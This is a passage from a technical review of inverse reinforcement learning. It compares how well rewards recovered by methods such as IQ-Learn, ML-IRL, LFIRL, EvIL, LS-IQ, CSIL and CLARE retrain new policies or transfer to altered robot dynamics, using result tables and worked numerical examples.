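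ML-IRL's developers attributed the failure to IQ-Learn deriving its reward indirectly, from an approximate soft Q-function. They argued that such a reward can be inaccurate and depends heavily on the original dynamics. Garg and colleagues had themselves warned that this dependence prevents "trivial use on reward transfer settings".

The theory of exact retraining supports this explanation. If the developers used the transition form of the reward, the old policy remains the best one under any new dynamics. For the disabled ant, the old policy is a gait for four working legs. The paper does not specify which form they used.

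The developers also objected that IQ-Learn's Q-function does not strictly satisfy the soft Bellman equation. With discrete actions, this objection is wrong about the recovered reward, which satisfies the equation by construction. It is partly valid for the ant task, where actions are continuous, because Q there is the actor's value function rather than the optimal one.

### Other explanations for the ant result

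IQ-Learn may not have learned the original task properly. ML-IRL's developers found its training unstable and could not reproduce Garg and colleagues' scores on Ant or Humanoid, so they used the published scores in their main comparison. In the runs they did report, IQ-Learn scored 2,981 on Hopper (Garg and colleagues reported 3,546), 4,176 on Half-Cheetah (5,077) and 3,961 on Walker (5,134). Both sets of scores came from training on one demonstration.

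The training settings may have contributed. According to the appendix of *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, every method in the ant test used networks with two layers of 64 units and a learning rate of 0.003. Garg and colleagues had used layers of 256 units and a learning rate of 0.0003 for the Q-network. In complex environments, they set the actor's learning rate to 0.00003, a hundredth of the rate in the ant test, because this kept training stable.

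IQ-Learn also failed at data transfer, where no reward was frozen, so freezing the reward cannot fully explain its failure. Freezing did seem to lower the scores of the successful methods, since ML-IRL scored 34 points lower with a frozen reward than with one that kept adapting, and f-IRL scored 32 points lower. A retraining run on the normal ant would have helped to separate these causes, because if IQ-Learn's reward had failed there too, the change of dynamics would not explain the failure.

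Another difficulty is that IQ-Learn's reward depends on the action, while ML-IRL and f-IRL used rewards that depend only on the state. ML-IRL can also learn an action-dependent reward, but its developers did not transfer one. Fu and colleagues tested both kinds of reward for AIRL in their original experiment. On the disabled ant, the state-only reward scored 130.3 and the action-dependent reward scored −41.4, so action-dependence can ruin transfer even when the reward isn't computed from a Q-function. The 130.3 matches the figure in the table above, so ML-IRL's developers may have copied it from this experiment.

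On the normal ant, ML-IRL scored 4,984 from one demonstration with an action-dependent reward, compared with 4,675 with a state-only reward. The action-dependent version also scored higher with five and ten demonstrations. The other robots showed no consistent pattern. With five demonstrations, the action-dependent version scored higher on two of five robots in the 2022 paper, but on all five in a journal version, *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024). These scores measure imitation, not retraining, because the policies trained alongside their rewards.

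The journal version repeats the ant transfer figures exactly, so it is not a replication. In its main comparison, IQ-Learn's scores on Ant and Humanoid are copied and come from one demonstration, while the other methods' scores come from five. The evidence from the damaged ant is therefore one average per method, without error bars, and IQ-Learn's training was in doubt.

A fairer comparison for state-only ML-IRL would be with the IQ-Learn variant that Garg and colleagues proposed for learning state-only rewards. This variant replaces the expert's actions in the objective with actions drawn from the current policy, so it can learn from the expert's states alone. On Hopper, it scored 3,465 with ten demonstrations, close to the expert's 3,533, but only 2,507 with one. Garg and colleagues did not report retraining or transferring its rewards.

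### IQ-Learn with shifted starts and goals

In two other experiments, Garg and colleagues changed where episodes start or where the goal is, then scored the policy that IQ-Learn had trained. Neither experiment trained a new policy on a frozen reward, so neither tested whether the reward transfers.

In LunarLander, a craft normally starts near the top centre of the screen and has to land. Garg and colleagues moved the start to the top left but used demonstrations from the usual start. Offline IQ-Learn failed, and the craft typically flew off the screen. Online IQ-Learn was given ten demonstrations and also collected its own data from the new starting point. It moved the craft sideways to the centre and then landed as the expert does, with an average score of 250.

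Garg and colleagues got better results when they applied the reward penalty to the learner's states as well as the expert's. They reasoned that this makes the implicit reward generalise to states outside the demonstrations. That fits the analysis of the penalty, but only retraining a new policy would have tested the reward itself.

The other experiment used a simulated two-joint arm that has to reach a target, with a new target position in every episode. An expert scores about 990.

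| Demonstrations | Offline IQ-Learn | Online IQ-Learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 105 | 271 |
| 5 | 120 | 485 |
| 10 | 211 | 545 |
| 20 | 325 | 735 |
| 50 | not reported | 926 |

Behavioural cloning scored 325 with 50 demonstrations, and GAIL scored 440. Garg and colleagues concluded that IQ-Learn can learn a reward that generalises over goals. But a policy that learned to move towards whichever target it observes would earn the same scores, even if the reward computed from its Q-function were useless for training another policy.

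The gap between the two columns still matters for retraining. With 20 demonstrations, the online learner scored more than twice as much as the offline one. If a Q-function trained only on expert data is that much worse at choosing actions for new targets, there is little reason to trust the reward computed from it for those targets.

### What theory requires for transfer

The ant test was demanding because the reward was learned from one demonstration on one body. Cao and colleagues' proof that two different environments can determine a reward assumes that the expert's policy in each is fully known. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) showed that conditions of this kind no longer guarantee transfer when the policies have to be estimated from demonstrations. Transfer then depends on how strongly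 the environments differ, which they quantify with principal angles, a geometric measure of the separation between two subspaces. They guarantee that the learned reward transfers to any dynamics when there are at least two experts in sufficiently different environments, but only to small changes in dynamics when there is one expert.

The example with states S, G and X shows why the size of the difference matters. Suppose a second expert has the same reward but faces an environment where, with probability p, each action in S leads to the other action's usual destination. The log-odds that this expert goes right are 4 + 1.8pV(X). If the destinations always swap, a few dozen visits to S are enough for a rough estimate of V(X). If they swap only 1% of the time, each unit of V(X) changes the log-odds by 0.018, and estimating V(X) to within about 1 takes more than 150,000 visits. Given the experts'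 complete policies, V(X) could be calculated exactly in either environment.

Other theoretical work bounds the learner's loss of performance without trying to identify the reward. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* cites an analysis by Viano and colleagues, in which the bound grows with the distance between the learner's transition probabilities and the expert's. Disabling two of the ant's four legs changes the outcome of nearly every action, so a bound of this type would allow a large loss.

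### Retraining in the original environment

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (September 2026) is closer to the simplest case. The paper tests its method, LFIRL, by training policies on the recovered reward with soft actor-critic, a standard maximum-entropy algorithm for continuous actions, and scoring them in the original environment.

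Unlike IQ-Learn, LFIRL learns its soft Q-function by first training a diffusion policy to imitate the expert. This policy is a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise, and it can be used to compute the slope of the log-probability with respect to the action. For a softmax expert, this slope equals the slope of Q, so LFIRL trains a Q-network to match it near the expert's actions. LFIRL also requires the Q-network to score the expert's actions higher than slightly altered ones by a set margin.

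The slopes leave one number per state undetermined, the same ambiguity as in IQ-Learn. A second network sets these numbers and is trained to keep the implied rewards small and Q close to zero in end states. The reward network is trained to predict the clipped values of Q(s,a) − γV(s′) on the demonstrations and on trajectories from a reference policy, which can act at random. LFIRL's reward network therefore has training targets in some of the states that a new policy visits early on, but those targets still come from a Q-network trained near expert actions.

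In PointMaze, LFIRL's policies succeeded 98% of the time in the U-shaped maze, 39% in the medium one and 31% in the large one. The recovered reward's correlation with the true reward was almost the same in the U-shaped and large mazes, so it did not predict this drop. Exploration is harder in a large maze, so some of the failures may not be due to errors in the recovered reward. Training a policy on the true reward with the same budget would have shown how many, but the paper does not report this comparison.

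The paper's appendix has more favourable results from three simulated robots, using demonstrations from experts trained with soft actor-critic. It does not describe how the returns were obtained. LFIRL outputs only a reward, so the returns presumably come from policies trained on that reward, as in the mazes. The two LFIRL columns differ in the reference policy, which was either uniformly random or an untrained network with Gaussian action noise.

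| Robot | LFIRL, uniform reference | LFIRL, Gaussian reference | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 285 | 208 | 316 |
| Walker2d | 4,933 | 4,722 | 5,861 |
| Hopper | 3,414 | 3,868 | 4,098 |

The better version reached between 84% and 94% of the expert's return on each robot. Retraining on a reward computed from a soft Q-function can therefore work reasonably well, at least when the experts are nearly softmax-optimal and the reward network also trains on non-expert data. The choice of reference mattered most on Swimmer, where the Gaussian version reached only 66%. LFIRL's theory measures the entropy bonus relative to the reference policy, so retraining would have to use the same bonus to match the theory exactly. Ordinary soft actor-critic uses plain entropy, which is equivalent only when the reference is uniform.

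**Sensitivity to the settings.** Halving the margin between expert and altered actions lowered LFIRL's success rate in the U-shaped maze from 98% to 57%, and doubling it lowered the rate to 61%. Raising the diffusion noise eightfold lowered the rate to 68%. These scores depend on the task's true goal, so someone who had only demonstrations could not use them to choose the margin.

In the same paper, removing the network that supplies the free number for each state also lowered performance on every task evaluated. In theory, this should not have affected retraining, because adding the same number to every Q-value in a state only shapes the reward. The drop is evidence that practical retraining is far enough from exact for shaping to matter. LFIRL departs from the exact conditions in several ways that could explain the drop. Clipping does not preserve shaping, the reward network has errors,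 and without the extra network nothing pushes the values of end states towards zero.

Cutting the demonstrations to a half and then a quarter (from 2,000 to 500 in the mazes) also lowered LFIRL's scores. The paper attributes this to larger gaps between expert actions, because the Q-network learns from the slopes around those actions. Replacing the diffusion policy with one trained by flow matching, a related generative method, generally lowered the scores too. The paper suggests that the flow-matching policy's less accurate slopes led to a worse Q-function and therefore a worse reward.

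The LFIRL paper compares LFIRL with eight other methods, including IQ-Learn, in maze experiments and in Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm has four subtasks to complete. It describes LFIRL's results as the best or nearly the best in most settings. The plots suggest that not every method's reward was used to train a new policy, although the text implies that all of them were. The plots show the other methods' scores as curves over training steps, and LFIRL's score as a single final level because LFIRL produces a reward only at the end. The steps count interactions with the environment for the online methods, which include IQ-Learn, and transitions sampled from the data set for the offline methods.

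These are the natural units for scoring each rival's own policy as it learns. Scoring a fresh policy at every point on the curve would have required a separate reinforcement learning run each time, and neither the text nor the appendix describes such runs. If the curves show the rivals' own policies, they don't measure the results of retraining on IQ-Learn's reward. The comparison would then also put LFIRL at a disadvantage, since its policy had to learn from a frozen reward.

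On two harder manipulation tasks, the paper tested only whether each reward separated good trajectories from bad ones, without training any policies. Like a correlation, this tests the reward only in the states those trajectories visit.

### Adversarial rewards that fail in their own environment

The clearest experiments on retraining in the original environment concern adversarial rewards. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained a GAIL-style method on 100 expert trajectories per robot, froze the final reward and used it to train new policies from scratch on the same, unmodified robots. On Ant, the new policies ended with a negative return. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they stopped improving well below the expert's level.

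Sapora and colleagues' explanation concerns how much reinforcement learning takes place between reward updates. The classical nested search tests every candidate reward by training a policy to completion on it. Adversarial training skips this test because it alternates small updates to the policy and the reward. Its final reward only has to guide a nearly trained policy, so it is not guaranteed to work for training a new policy from scratch.

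They made three main changes to the training:

- A buffer keeps the trajectories of all earlier policies, so that the reward model does not forget what it learned about clumsy behaviour.
- Five reward models train alongside five separate learners, and the final reward is the average of the five. This is meant to dilute an unusually high reward that one model gives to a state its learner never visited.
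- Random resets occasionally return a learner to its untrained state, less often as training goes on, so that the reward models keep seeing beginners.

With these changes, retraining gave much better policies on all the robots, though it remained slow on Walker and Ant. To compare the changes, Sapora and colleagues measured the correlation between the recovered and true rewards on Ant.

| Version | One learner | Five learners |
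| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic method | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Basic method with a buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Basic method with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Basic method with a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Full method without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Resets made the largest difference. Adding only resets brought the five-learner version almost to the level of the full method, and removing them from the full method did more harm than removing the buffer. A larger reward network made the correlation worse, so the basic method's problem was not a lack of capacity. The correlations cover only states the learner visited.

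Because retraining was slow, Sapora and colleagues added a learned shaping term, which they found by evolutionary search. The search tried 64 variations of the term at a time, trained a new policy with each, and adjusted the term towards the variations whose policies learned fastest. Over 300 generations this takes 19,200 training runs per robot, most of them cut short, so it is practical only with a simulator that needs little compute. With the evolved term, new policies matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid, and on Ant they scored thousands of points more than policies trained on the basic method's reward.

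The improved rewards also transferred to altered robots. In one test, a random action replaced the policy's choice 5% of the time. In another, limb lengths and joint ranges differed from those in the demonstrations. New policies trained on the improved reward did better than behavioural cloning in both tests, and the shaping term helped further. All these rewards depended only on the state, so the results give little evidence about how an action-dependent reward would transfer.

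### What carries over to soft-Q rewards

Sapora and colleagues tested an adversarial method rather than a soft-Q method, and the failure they found has a different cause. The final reward of an adversarial method need not be one that the expert's policy maximises, so even perfect retraining could give a bad policy. With a reward computed from a soft Q-function, exact retraining recovers the learned policy. If the learned policy is good but retraining in the original environment gives a bad one, the retraining must have been inexact.

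Both kinds of reward lack data from untrained policies. Online IQ-Learn already stores learner data in a replay buffer, so it should forget less than the basic GAIL-style method. Offline IQ-Learn has no learner data to store, so neither a buffer nor resets can help unless someone collects experience in the environment.

Resetting the policy is awkward even in online training. With discrete actions, IQ-Learn has no separate policy to reset, because its policy is the softmax of Q. With continuous actions, researchers could reset the actor, but the reward formula subtracts the actor's value. An untrained actor has a low value, so the recovered reward would immediately rise for transitions into almost every state. It would be safer to train a separate new policy on the current reward and add its transitions to the buffer, without resetting the actor.

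A new policy benefits from training on the average of the rewards from several soft Q-functions, because the average penalizes entering states where the models disagree about which action is better. The averaged reward subtracts the mean of the models' soft values. Because log-sum-exp is convex, this mean is at least as large as the soft value of the averaged Q-function, and the difference acts as the penalty.

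For example, suppose one model gives two actions the Q-values 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10. Each model's soft value is about 10, but the averaged Q-values are 5 and 5, which give a soft value of 5.69. The reward for entering the state is therefore lower by 4.31γ than it would be if computed from the averaged Q-function. If the models differ only by a constant added to all of a state's Q-values, this penalty is zero, which is correct because that difference is only reward shaping. The penalty does not reflect errors that all the models share.

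Shaping could also speed up retraining on a soft-Q reward. Sapora and colleagues tried the expert's value function as a shaping term. It helped on Ant but slowed learning on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, probably because its values were accurate only in states that a skilled policy visits. Such inaccuracy would not matter with a soft-Q reward, because adding γV(s′) − V(s), with the same V that the reward formula used, cancels the value terms exactly and leaves log π(a|s). A new policy then needs to look only one step ahead, but it would be copying the learned policy in every state, including those the demonstrations did not cover.

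## How can the reward be constrained away from the demonstrations?

Demonstrations contain no evidence about actions that nobody took or states that nobody visited, so any method that constrains the reward for them has to add an assumption. Existing methods give an unseen state-action pair a fixed low value, a value within a bound, a neutral value, or a value that falls with distance from the data. Some of these methods learn the reward directly instead of computing it from a soft Q-function, but they still need an assumption about unseen pairs.

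### Fixed values for unseen actions

Cascaded supervised inverse reinforcement learning (Klein et al., 2013) is an early method that recovers a reward by subtraction. It first trains a classifier to predict the expert's action. The classifier's scores rank the actions in each state, much as Q-values do, so the method computes a reward for each demonstrated step by taking the score of the expert's action and subtracting the discounted score of the action chosen in the next state. A regression then extends these rewards to other state-action pairs. Because the demonstrations contain only expert actions, the method adds artificial examples that give every other action in a demonstrated state a low reward.

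In the example with states S, G and X, this rule covers going left from S but neither action in X, because X is not a demonstrated state. If the regression extrapolates a reward of 1 to every step in X, then X is worth 16.9, as it was with a separate reward network. Going left is then worth 14.2 even if the rule sets its reward to −1, while going right is worth only 1.

SQIL's fixed rewards need no regression. Treated as a table, with 1 for demonstrated pairs and 0 for all others, they also cover X. But if the agent is also rewarded for entropy, a state where every reward is 0 can still have a high value. Choosing evenly between two actions forever adds 0.69 per step, which gives X a value of 6.9 and going left a value of 6.2. A new policy trained on these rewards would therefore leave the expert's route almost every time. Scaling the entropy bonus by 0.01 reduces the value of going left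 to 0.06 and solves the problem in this example.

SQIL's labels are also hard to reuse in continuous tasks, because a new policy almost never repeats a demonstrated pair exactly and would receive 0 nearly everywhere. The labels also depend on who produced the transition. If the learner imitates the expert perfectly, the same action receives 1 in the expert's data and 0 in the learner's, for an average of 0.5. To get a reward for retraining, someone would have to compute it from SQIL's Q-function by subtraction, which brings back the extrapolation problem.

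### A bound that depends on where the learner has been

LS-IQ's optimal reward is bounded because its penalty covers both expert and learner data. A short calculation gives the limits. For one state-action pair, let d_E be the pair's share of the expert's visits and d_π its share of the learner's. Leaving entropy aside, the pair contributes

(d_E − d_π) r − c [ w d_E + (1 − w) d_π ] r²

to the objective, where c is the strength of the penalty and w is the expert's weight in the mixture. Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal reward:

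r = (d_E − d_π) / ( 2c [ w d_E + (1 − w) d_π ] )

The reward is highest, at 1/(2wc), for state-action pairs that only the expert visits, and lowest, at −1/(2(1 − w)c), for pairs that only the learner visits. With an even mixture (w = 1/2) and c = 1, these limits are 1 and −1. If w = 1, the penalty covers only expert data, as in IQ-Learn's theory, and the reward has no lower limit.

The bound does not cover state-action pairs that neither the expert nor the policy visits, because the formula then gives 0/0. It also holds only for the exact optimum, and a fitted Q-network can imply larger rewards. LS-IQ clips the Q-values used as training targets to between −100 and 100 (for c = 1 and γ = 0.99), but a value of 100 followed by a value of −100 can still imply a reward as high as 100 + 0.99 × 100 = 199.

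The formula makes retraining depend on what the replay buffer contains. If the learner imitates the expert perfectly, d_π equals d_E and the optimal reward is 0 all along the expert's route. Old mistakes in the buffer keep the route attractive. Suppose they make up half the buffer and the other half matches the expert. The reward is then (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.33 on the route and −1 for the mistakes. If the buffer discards those old transitions, training no longer keeps the reward for the same mistakes at −1, and a fresh policy is likely to make them again.

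Al-Hafez and colleagues departed from this formula to stabilise training. On expert data, they replaced the usual target, which depends on the next state's estimated value, with a fixed 100, the discounted value of earning a reward of 1 at every step forever. If the Q-network fits this target at successive expert steps, the recovered reward is 100 − 99 = 1, even when the learner imitates perfectly. They acknowledge that this biases the method towards expert data and that their justification is only intuitive, but the change significantly improved performance. LS-IQ matched or beat competing methods with between 1 and 25 demonstrations. Those scores measure the policies trained alongside the Q-function, so they don't show how well a new policy trained on the final reward would perform.

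### Why end states need their own rule

A penalty on unfamiliar behaviour can make ending the episode attractive. Suppose an agent has left the expert's route and receives −1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted total is −100 if it never gets back to the route, but only −1 if it crashes on the next step and the end state is given a value of 0.

IQ-Learn's implementation sets the value of every end state to 0, which creates an incentive to crash rather than keep wandering off the route. LS-IQ removes this incentive by giving end states that the learner reaches a value of −100. Crashing is then no better than wandering forever, and any way back to the route is better than either.

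Al-Hafez and colleagues tested this change on a small task in which a point must reach the centre of a square. Entering a red area ends the episode, and the expert never goes there. The agent solved the task with LS-IQ's treatment but failed to reach the centre consistently with IQ-Learn's. They suspect that the same bias explains why one version of IQ-Learn did badly on Walker and Hopper, where falling ends the episode.

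LS-IQ gives an end state a value of +100 when the expert reaches it and −100 when the learner does, so a goal that both reach has two values. The target for the last step is then 100 in the expert's data and −100 in the learner's. If both reach the goal equally often, the fitted Q-value is 0. Subtracting the goal's discounted value from this gives a reward of −99 with the expert's value and +99 with the learner's. These rewards average out during training, but anyone retraining a policy has to pick one value for the goal.

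In drone flight, an episode ends when the drone reaches the goal or hits an obstacle. In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) found these end states especially difficult to define and manage for a drone that flies by camera, so they designed their inverse soft Q-learning method to handle them specially. The trained policy flew real drones through forests at an average of 7 metres per second, although this tests the policy and not the reward.

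### A neutral value far from the data

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, proposed a reward that should fade to zero in unfamiliar states. Their method, CSIL, first clones the expert's behaviour by supervised learning. It then compares the clone q with a prior policy p, usually one that chooses uniformly among all actions:

r(s,a) = α [ log q(a|s) − log p(a|s) ]

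α is a temperature. The reward is positive for actions that the clone prefers to the prior and negative for those it avoids. If q equals p in a state, every action there has a reward of 0. This leads to the rule Watson and colleagues intended: nonnegative rewards for demonstrated state-action pairs, negative rewards for other actions in demonstrated states, and 0 for all actions in unseen states.

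With α = 1 and k equally likely actions under the prior, this is the log-probability part of the IQ-Learn reward plus the constant log k. In the example, if the clone goes right 98% of the time in S, the reward is 0.68 for going right and −3.33 for going left. The reward for going left no longer depends on a guess for V(X), because CSIL drops the value terms. If the clone chooses each action equally often in X, every step there has a reward of 0.

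A new policy has to be trained with an entropy bonus that matches the reward. CSIL's theory measures the bonus relative to the prior, so choosing evenly in X earns no bonus, and a new policy trained with the same temperature goes right 98% of the time. With the ordinary entropy bonus, X would be worth 6.9 and going left 2.9, more than the 0.68 for going right.

**Why an agent returns to familiar states.** If retraining uses the same temperature α, the average reward per step for copying the clone equals the penalty for departing from the prior (both are 0.60 in S), so the agent has no reason to return to familiar states. Watson and colleagues therefore use a lower temperature β in the reinforcement learning stage. Copying the clone in S then earns a net 0.60(α − β) per step, while acting at random in an unseen state still earns 0, so the agent has a reason to return to the demonstrations.

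Policies fine-tuned with a uniform prior diverged in practice, so Watson and colleagues instead penalised departures from the cloned policy. An agent that matches the clone incurs no penalty and keeps the full reward in familiar states. However, the penalty also discourages the agent from exploring other actions that the reward favours.

A table can store the uniform prior policy for every unseen state, but an ordinary network extrapolates. Watson and colleagues observed that, away from the data, its policy typically drifts to the limits of the action range. If the cloned policy is also confident there, the reward can be large. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and the cloned policy's actions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. When α = 1, the most likely action has a reward of 4.4, whether or not the state is in the demonstrations.

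Their remedy is a network with a wide final layer of periodic functions, which approximates a stationary Gaussian process. This is a statistical model whose predictions return to a fixed average and a fixed spread as inputs become less like the training data. They set that spread so that the policy returns to roughly uniform actions. In their illustrations, the modified network did this, while an ordinary one assigned strongly positive or negative rewards to arbitrary regions.

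The modified network still only approximates the intended behaviour. To stop a learner from exploiting the remaining errors, Watson and colleagues suggest using the learner's new data to adjust the reward during reinforcement learning. This adjustment also made the ordinary network's reward more uniform away from the demonstrations. Retraining on a frozen reward would lack these corrections unless they were completed before the reward was frozen.

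### Tests of the neutral rule

The cleanest test used two small tabular environments with known dynamics, where a policy can revert exactly to the prior. The "dense" environment had several goals and random starting states, and the "sparse" one had one start, one goal and one forbidden state. Watson and colleagues trained each method without wind, then added a random wind that pushed the agent off course.

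| Method | Dense | Dense, windy | Sparse | Sparse, windy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 0.266 | 0.123 | 1.237 | 0.052 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.200 | 0.086 | 1.237 | 0.002 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.244 | 0.104 | 1.237 | 0.002 |
| GAIL | 0.253 | 0.105 | 1.237 | 0.043 |
| CSIL | 0.257 | 0.107 | 1.237 | 0.044 |

In the sparse environment, every method in the table matched the expert until the wind took the agent into unfamiliar states. IQ-Learn then did no better than behavioural cloning, while CSIL recovered most of the expert's score. A reward from a simple classifier also gave a score of 0.044, so CSIL's particular formula was not essential. This test comes close to retraining, since exact planning with known dynamics gives the same result whatever policy it starts from. It supports assigning zero reward in unseen states, but doesn't show how close to zero a network's reward would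 stay there.

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied a fixed CSIL reward to much harder problems. They fine-tuned the behaviour of pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, on six simulated manipulation tasks. A smaller trainable policy proposed an action at every step, and the robot executed the average of this action and pi-0.5's. Success reached at least 90% on five tasks, including a threading task where it rose from 14% to 92%. The method made little progress on the sixth, a long assembly task. On a real robot arm that had to push a cube along a track, it performed almost perfectly after about 28 minutes of interaction.

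Scherer and colleagues compared CSIL with an agent that had the same policy network, pretraining and initial data, but received a constant reward of −1 per step until it succeeded. They measured regret on a scale from 0 (always succeeding during training) to 5 (never succeeding). CSIL's regret was 1.04 on a threading task, compared with 4.83 for the other agent, and 0.24 on a coffee-making task, compared with 3.12. This comparison helps to isolate the effect of the reward, but the agents also differed in whether training penalised departures from the clone, so the reward may not account for the whole gap. Neither agent started from a newly initialised policy.

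The reward also depended on the quality of the clone. When the small policy learned only corrections to pi-0.5's actions, its reward separated expert behaviour from the learner's less clearly than when it learned the expert's full actions. Scherer and colleagues suggest that the corrections mostly reflected pi-0.5's approximation errors, which are a poor guide to what the expert would do. They warn that the method works less well with too few demonstrations and reinforces an expert's bad habits, such as hesitation.

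Positive rewards created another problem in tasks that end on success, because an agent could collect more reward by never finishing. Watson and colleagues subtracted the highest reward their formula could give from every reward, so that none was positive. An unseen state then has a negative reward instead of zero. This suits manipulation tasks in which only success ends the episode. If a crash could also end the episode with no further penalty, the same shift would encourage an agent to crash.

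### Lowering the reward where a model leaves the data

In *CLARE*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) named reward extrapolation error and proposed a conservative remedy. Their method fits a dynamics model to expert data and more varied, often worse, behaviour. It then alternates between training a policy inside the model on the current reward and updating the reward network to lower its values on the policy's simulated behaviour and raise them on the recorded data. If the policy finds a region of spuriously high reward, its simulated visits there cause the update to lower that reward.

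How much CLARE raises the reward of each recorded state-action pair depends on how certain the dynamics model is about that pair. If the model is too uncertain about an expert pair, CLARE takes away the pair's usual weight and divides it equally among all recorded pairs where the model is more certain. For example, if the model is too uncertain about 1,000 of 10,000 expert pairs, a tenth of the expert weight moves to the more certain pairs. Some of that weight may go to poor behaviour, because the rule depends on the model's accuracy and not on the quality of the action.

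CLARE can lower the reward of an unseen pair only if the simulated policy reaches it. In the example, suppose the data never show an agent going left from S, and the model wrongly predicts that left leads to G. The simulated policy then never enters X, so CLARE does not correct the reward there. CLARE also learns its reward in a loop while the policy keeps changing, as do the adversarial methods that Sapora and colleagues tested.

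Yue and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between the expert's average reward per step and that of a policy trained in the model. One term is the model's error along the policy's simulated path multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 at γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the gap can never exceed 2, but a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step already adds 1.98 to the bound. The bound is therefore informative only for very accurate models or shorter horizons. It shows why CLARE should keep the policy where the model is reliable, but gives no guarantee for a new policy trained on the reward in the real environment.

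CLARE scored well on simulated robots when expert data were scarce. With 5,000 expert transitions and 5,000 random ones, it scored 2,874 on Walker and 1,892 on Hopper, compared with 257 and 524 for IQ-Learn. With 10,000 expert transitions and no random ones, IQ-Learn scored higher on Hopper, with 2,854 to CLARE's 2,605. CLARE's advantage on the mixed data therefore probably comes in large part from its use of the random transitions.

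Yue and colleagues also tested retraining by replacing the environment's true reward with CLARE's learned one and training a policy online with soft actor-critic. They describe the learned reward as highly instructive and found training more stable than with the true reward, which they attribute to the learned reward's penalties for risky behaviour. This is direct evidence that a conservative reward can train a policy outside the training loop that produced it. But CLARE's reward comes from an explicit network trained on simulated behaviour, so the result does not apply to a reward computed from IQ-Learn's Q-function.

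*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* later reported less favourable results. CLARE's reward had an average correlation of 0.54 with the true reward on single steps, almost the same as IQ-Learn's 0.53, and only 0.24 on the robot-arm kitchen task. CLARE deliberately lowers rewards for unfamiliar behaviour, including behaviour that the true reward favours. Its reward may therefore still be useful despite a low correlation, but the low correlation does make it a poor estimate of what the expert wanted.

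Yue and colleagues' results improved as they made CLARE more conservative, but the best setting varied between tasks, so they tuned it for each one. Someone with only demonstrations could not tune it by comparing true returns.

### Lowering the reward near the data

*SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on how often the expert visits similar states and actions. A network estimates successor features, the discounted sum of the features an agent will encounter if it keeps behaving like the expert, and the reward is the length of this vector. The network could easily overestimate the reward for unfamiliar inputs, so the method adds artificial negative examples.

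These examples are the expert's states and actions with small random changes added, and their target reward falls as their distance from the originals grows. The target is multiplied by exp(−d/σ²), where d is the distance and σ sets how quickly the reward falls. At a distance of σ², the target is 37% of its original value. Multiplying works here because the reward is the length of a vector, which is never negative. At the same distance, an IQ-Learn reward of −3 would rise to −1.1, so a soft-Q version would need to subtract a penalty instead.

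Azad and colleagues tested the rule by adding noise to expert trajectories for a robot hand that moves a ball. Without negative examples, the network gave noisy trajectories almost the same total reward as the originals, except when the noise was large. With negative examples, the total dropped at the first level of noise and then fell steeply. In a small maze with ten demonstrated paths, maps of the reward showed a similar improvement around those paths.

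Their assumption covers only the neighbourhood of the demonstrations. Azad and colleagues state that the reward can still be too high for pairs far from the expert's behaviour, and they consider the reward better suited to offline training, where a policy has little chance to explore. Their warning applies directly to retraining in the environment, because a random starting policy would soon leave the region that the negative examples cover, and a high reward further out could attract it permanently.

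### Anchors around expert actions

LFIRL applies a similar local assumption to the Q-function. Its loss for a nearby altered action a′ is

max( 0, m − [ Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) ] )

where a is the expert's action and m is the required margin. The loss is zero once the expert's action scores at least m higher. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* keeps this requirement local because a state may have several good actions. In a task where a robot pushes a block, for instance, it may be able to go round either side.

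The margin can conflict with LFIRL's other source of information, the slope of the expert's log-probability. Suppose the expert's actions follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the temperature is 1. The true soft Q-value then falls by one unit at 1.4σ from the average action, so requiring a margin of 1 for a much closer action makes the Q-function too steep. The paper suggests that this kind of conflict may explain why LFIRL did worse with a large margin. Changing the weight on the margin loss mattered less. Halving or doubling it changed success rates in the three mazes by at most six percentage points.

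LFIRL uses trajectories from its reference policy to constrain rewards in states outside the demonstrations. It trains the network that sets the free number for each state to keep rewards small on both these trajectories and the expert's. In the example, suppose the Q-values in S are held fixed and the reference policy goes left once, then takes ten steps in X. V(X) would then be about −2.2, with a reward of −1.0 for going left and −0.9 for each step in X. Offline IQ-Learn, by contrast, leaves V(X) undetermined.

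V(X) does not determine which action in X is better. The Q-network still extrapolates its ranking of those actions from expert actions, and clipping only limits the size of the resulting rewards. Reference data therefore help more with setting the general level of reward in unfamiliar states than with choosing among actions there.

### When an unseen action is a good one

These rules protect a new policy by making actions absent from the demonstrations less attractive or by limiting their rewards. When such an action is better than the expert's, the rules err in different ways.

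| Method | Reward for unseen pairs | Error when an unseen action is good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Klein and colleagues' method | Low in demonstrated states, extrapolated elsewhere | Too low wherever the expert has been |
| SQIL | 0 | Less than for any demonstrated action |
| LS-IQ | Down to −1 where the learner has been, extrapolated elsewhere | Falls when the learner adopts the action |
| CSIL | Negative in demonstrated states, near 0 elsewhere | Too low near the data, no guidance far away |
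| CLARE | Lower where simulated behaviour leaves the data | Too low unless the other data support the action |
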